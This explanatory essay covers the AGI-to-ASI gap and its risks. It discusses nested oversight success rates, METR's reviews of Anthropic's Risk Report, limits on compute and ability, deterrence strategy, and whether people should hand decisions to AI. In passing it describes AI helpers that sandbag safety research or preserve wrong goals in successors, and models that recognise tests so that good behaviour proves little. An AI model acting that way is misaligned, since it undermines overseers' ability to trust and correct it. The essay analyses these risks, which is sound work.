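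None of the four success rates is a forecast for a real system. The games are simple, the models were deceptive only because a prompt told them to be, and the estimates come from lines fitted to a limited set of models. But the rates are a reason not to assume that a method that works across a small gap will work across a large one.

### Low risk because of limited ability

The leading companies' current safety arguments depend partly on the gap between AGI and ASI still being ahead of us. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed whether its models might work against the company or its users. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm in secret.

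In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training (training meant to give a model the intended goals). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing.

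Limited ability is a good reason to think a system is safe today, but it stops applying as the system improves. Anthropic notes, among other limitations, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also notes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about an earlier model. An ASI would presumably be better than today's models at recognising tests, so a company would need some other reason to trust it.

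### Years or months

If several years separate AGI from ASI, people could use AGI-level systems to work on the supervision problem. OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in July 2023. It wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run many copies of it, and solve the main technical problems within four years. The company disbanded the team responsible for the plan less than a year after announcing it.

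Institutions also need time. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The software explosion in Chan and colleagues' calculation takes about 17 months, so one like it would be over before a law proposed at its start had passed. If the interval is that short, governments and companies will have to do most of their preparation before AGI arrives, or before anyone agrees that it has.

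Nested oversight also takes time, because each step requires training and checking another model. If each training run takes three months, a chain of five steps would take at least 15 months.

More time doesn't automatically mean less risk. Engels and colleagues give a simple formula for the case where each new generation of AI carries the same probability *p* of permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control after *n* generations is

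*P* = (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If *p* is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance falls to one half after about 6.6 generations, which takes 20 months at four generations a year and more than six years at one a year. Slowing down delays the failure but doesn't make any generation safer unless people use the extra time to lower *p*.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that researchers will solve alignment well enough even after AGI, which they say is "by no means a given". They also suggest that alignment problems could slow progress, because companies can't make much use of systems they can't control.

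### Who checks the helpers

One objection to using AGI for safety research is that people would have to trust the AGI first. A system with the wrong goals could deliberately do the research badly (*sandbagging*) or recommend a training method that preserves those goals in its successor. METR's finding strengthens this objection. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do very much, that reason for trusting them weakens just as they become capable enough to do useful safety research.

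Honest AI helpers might not be enough either, because a faster algorithm is much easier to evaluate than a proof that a model is trustworthy. A year with a million artificial researchers could therefore bring ten years of progress in capabilities but only two in safety, leaving safety further behind than before.

People need to trust an AI less when they can verify its results. Barak and Edelman point out that society usually handles bad actors through prevention and deterrence as well as by teaching good values, while AI safety research has concentrated on values. They suggest using AI tools with only short-term goals to produce provably secure software. A proof that passes a checker is equally good whoever wrote it, and the software would also protect against human criminals. But this works only where someone can state precisely what "secure" means, and no checker can confirm that a proposed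 goal for an ASI is the one people would want.

An AGI-level assistant is also easier to check than an ASI. People can repeat some of its experiments, set it problems with known answers, and compare several systems, though copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. AI companies already ask models for this kind of help. In Anthropic's report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its models, including Claude. Such a review might find real errors, but it should count only as weak evidence that Claude is safe.

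### Where a ban would start

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and it does not call for developers to stop before AGI.

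In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, proposes not building full AGI either. He would prevent it mainly by limiting computing power, and suggests caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. He would still allow what he calls "Tool AI", which includes general systems at about human level as long as people can reliably control them.

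The two proposals are closer than their wording suggests, because Aguirre's full AGI already matches top experts at essentially everything. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise. The statement sets its limit between these two levels.

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a federal testing programme, and it defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people across *most* domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. Apart from the conditions about autonomy and self-modification, this is close to a definition of AGI.

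| System | Caught by the Statement | Caught by Aguirre's proposal | Superintelligence under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult level on most tasks | No | Only if it exceeds the computing caps or people can't control it | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| Top expert level on essentially all tasks | No | Yes | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| Far above every individual, but below a large organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the other conditions hold |

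Laws already in force mostly avoid the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which must show significant generality, and presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The US order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" adds no threshold.

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a company can calculate how much computing it will use before training starts. But the amount of computing only roughly indicates what the model will be able to do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a company could stay within a fixed cap of 10²⁷ operations and train a model that would have needed nine times as many when the cap was set. To keep the same limit on ability, a regulator would have to lower the cap every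 year, and would still miss improvements made after training.

### What an unclear threshold does

A limit defined by ability addresses what people are worried about, but nobody can measure that ability in advance. A regulator would have to predict whether a model that doesn't exist yet will outperform all humans on essentially all tasks. Even after the model is built, the answer may be unclear. Genewein and colleagues write that people given an ASI would not recognise it if they gave it only mundane tasks.

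Unclear limits also encourage evasion. A company whose model is near a limit gains by choosing a combining rule that puts the model below it, by not running tests that might show otherwise, or by keeping the model inside the company. US courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so a prosecution for "building superintelligence" might fail however dangerous the system was.

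A voluntary threshold at Anthropic, meant to give early warning that AI is automating the company's research, has already caused a milder version of this problem. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and the published version leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

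METR had unusually good access and Anthropic's cooperation. A government inspector facing a company that stood to lose billions would have a harder time.

Companies can also change voluntary thresholds. The August report lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy also drops its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show the risks are acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when nobody knows which abilities will matter, but a limit the company can revise is a weak constraint once crossing it becomes profitable.

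A ban on superintelligence alone would also need a safety margin. If an AGI could improve itself into an ASI within months, a law that applied only to the ASI would take effect too late to prevent it. Amodei has suggested that society may need limits on recursive self-improvement, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports. Such limits would apply to an activity instead of a level of intelligence, and inspectors could at least look for that activity. But Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, so it is unclear where ordinary programming help would end and self-improvement would begin.

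The tech industry is also divided over whether to slow down at all, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reports. The main drawbacks, according to Genewein and colleagues, are that a slowdown would delay advances in medicine and climate science, and that a country acting alone might only push development elsewhere.

### A lead in AGI and a lead in ASI

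A country that builds AGI first gains a large number of cheap, capable workers. Its rivals can gain the same once they catch up, so the lead is valuable but probably temporary. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, with interchangeable suppliers and falling prices. They make an exception for adversarial work such as cyber defence, where having the second-best model may mean losing.

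An ASI might give its owner an advantage that rivals never get the chance to match. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrent, for example by locating their hidden submarines, and so gain lasting dominance. Rivals who foresaw this would, the paper argues, sabotage the leading project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. The paper calls this threat *mutual assured AI malfunction* and suggests that it could discourage every state from racing to superintelligence.

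Faster AI research would make even a small lead matter more. If the leader's research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace instead of six months.

The deterrence argument is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons because progress towards ASI is harder to detect than a missile launch. Satellite images of a data centre can't show whether the model inside is being trained to write advertisements or to design its successor. With no visible boundary between AGI and ASI, a government might attack too early out of fear or too late out of complacency. The strategy also assumes that intelligence quickly turns into military power. Finding every submarine, for example, would also take sensors and ships, and rivals could respond while those were being built.

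### Should people ever hand over decisions?

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. In November 2026, Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly argued for keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic. The Straits Times quotes them warning of a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control".

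Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, which Axios had cited, and Axios stood by its report.

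Amodei distinguished between AI that governs people and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction works well for cars, but many government decisions are also tasks. Setting an interest rate requires forecasting inflation, which an ASI might do far better than any central bank, and choosing between the interests of savers and borrowers. A central bank could delegate the forecast and make the choice itself, but it would need to understand the forecast well enough to know which choices the system had already made on its behalf.

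The argument therefore applies mainly to ASI. A committee can usually tell when advice from an AGI-level system is poor. If an ASI's advice proved better than the committee's own judgment a hundred times in a row, overruling it would look irresponsible, and the committee's approval could become a formality without anyone deciding to hand over power. Companies also have an economic reason to make AI more autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive, as Genewein and colleagues note.

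The argument for handing decisions over to an ASI is that better decisions would save lives. But people may reasonably want to govern themselves even if an ASI could do it better. Keeping a human veto also makes practical sense, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether an ASI's advice is good or only looks good.

### Intelligence and power

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and that the change will take decades. They think debates about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change the world. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 20,000 years ago, but their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to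 tools, knowledge and institutions, and say people will be able to use AI in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is usually the slowest stage. Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases.

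On this view, the gap between AGI and ASI matters much less than it seems. A superhuman system would have only the power that people gave it through access to money, machines and legal authority. Companies would have commercial reasons to keep it under control, and a growing share of human work would involve controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think the limits on both come from the world rather than from human brains. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that greater intelligence is of little use in this kind of persuasion, and give the example of trying to get a dog to give up its bone.

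Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand failures and attacks, whatever their cause. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

Some evidence so far supports them. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI-written code, and several of AI's greatest successes have been in mathematics, where progress doesn't depend on reorganising factories. Their argument also usefully corrects scenarios in which an AI devises a plan and carries it out without meeting any obstacles.

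The argument is weaker where adoption is not a barrier. An attacker who wants to break a signature scheme doesn't need a hospital's approval or a new building. AI companies also adopt their own products very quickly, and their adoption matters most for recursive self-improvement. The expectation that people will keep AI under control assumes effective oversight, which becomes doubtful when the system is much more capable than its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that supervisors will have AI tools of their own, but it is then unclear who would check those tools.

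Each side is probably right about a different kind of power. Running an economy requires the cooperation of millions of people, who can withhold it, but destroying something often requires very little cooperation.

### Many gaps instead of one

Another reason not to plan around the distance from AGI to ASI is that it may not be a single distance. If AI's abilities are uneven, it could be superhuman at finding software flaws years before it could manage a school. Genewein and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps expect a series of transformative changes instead of one big step. They leave open whether the unevenness is a basic property of AI or only a result of comparing it with people.

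If progress is this uneven, its consequences will arrive at different times. Banks need new encryption when AI can break the old kind, whatever its other abilities. Supervision also fails at different times in different fields, because a proof is much easier to check than pension advice. How easily people can verify a system's work may therefore matter more than its general level of ability.

Planners can set thresholds for particular abilities, as Anthropic does for weapons and automated research. Such thresholds are easier to test than "AGI" or "superintelligence", and each one can trigger a specific response, such as tighter security for the model. But someone has to think of a dangerous ability before setting a threshold for it. A system that outperforms people at nearly everything will have abilities that no threshold covers, and it could combine several that seemed harmless separately.
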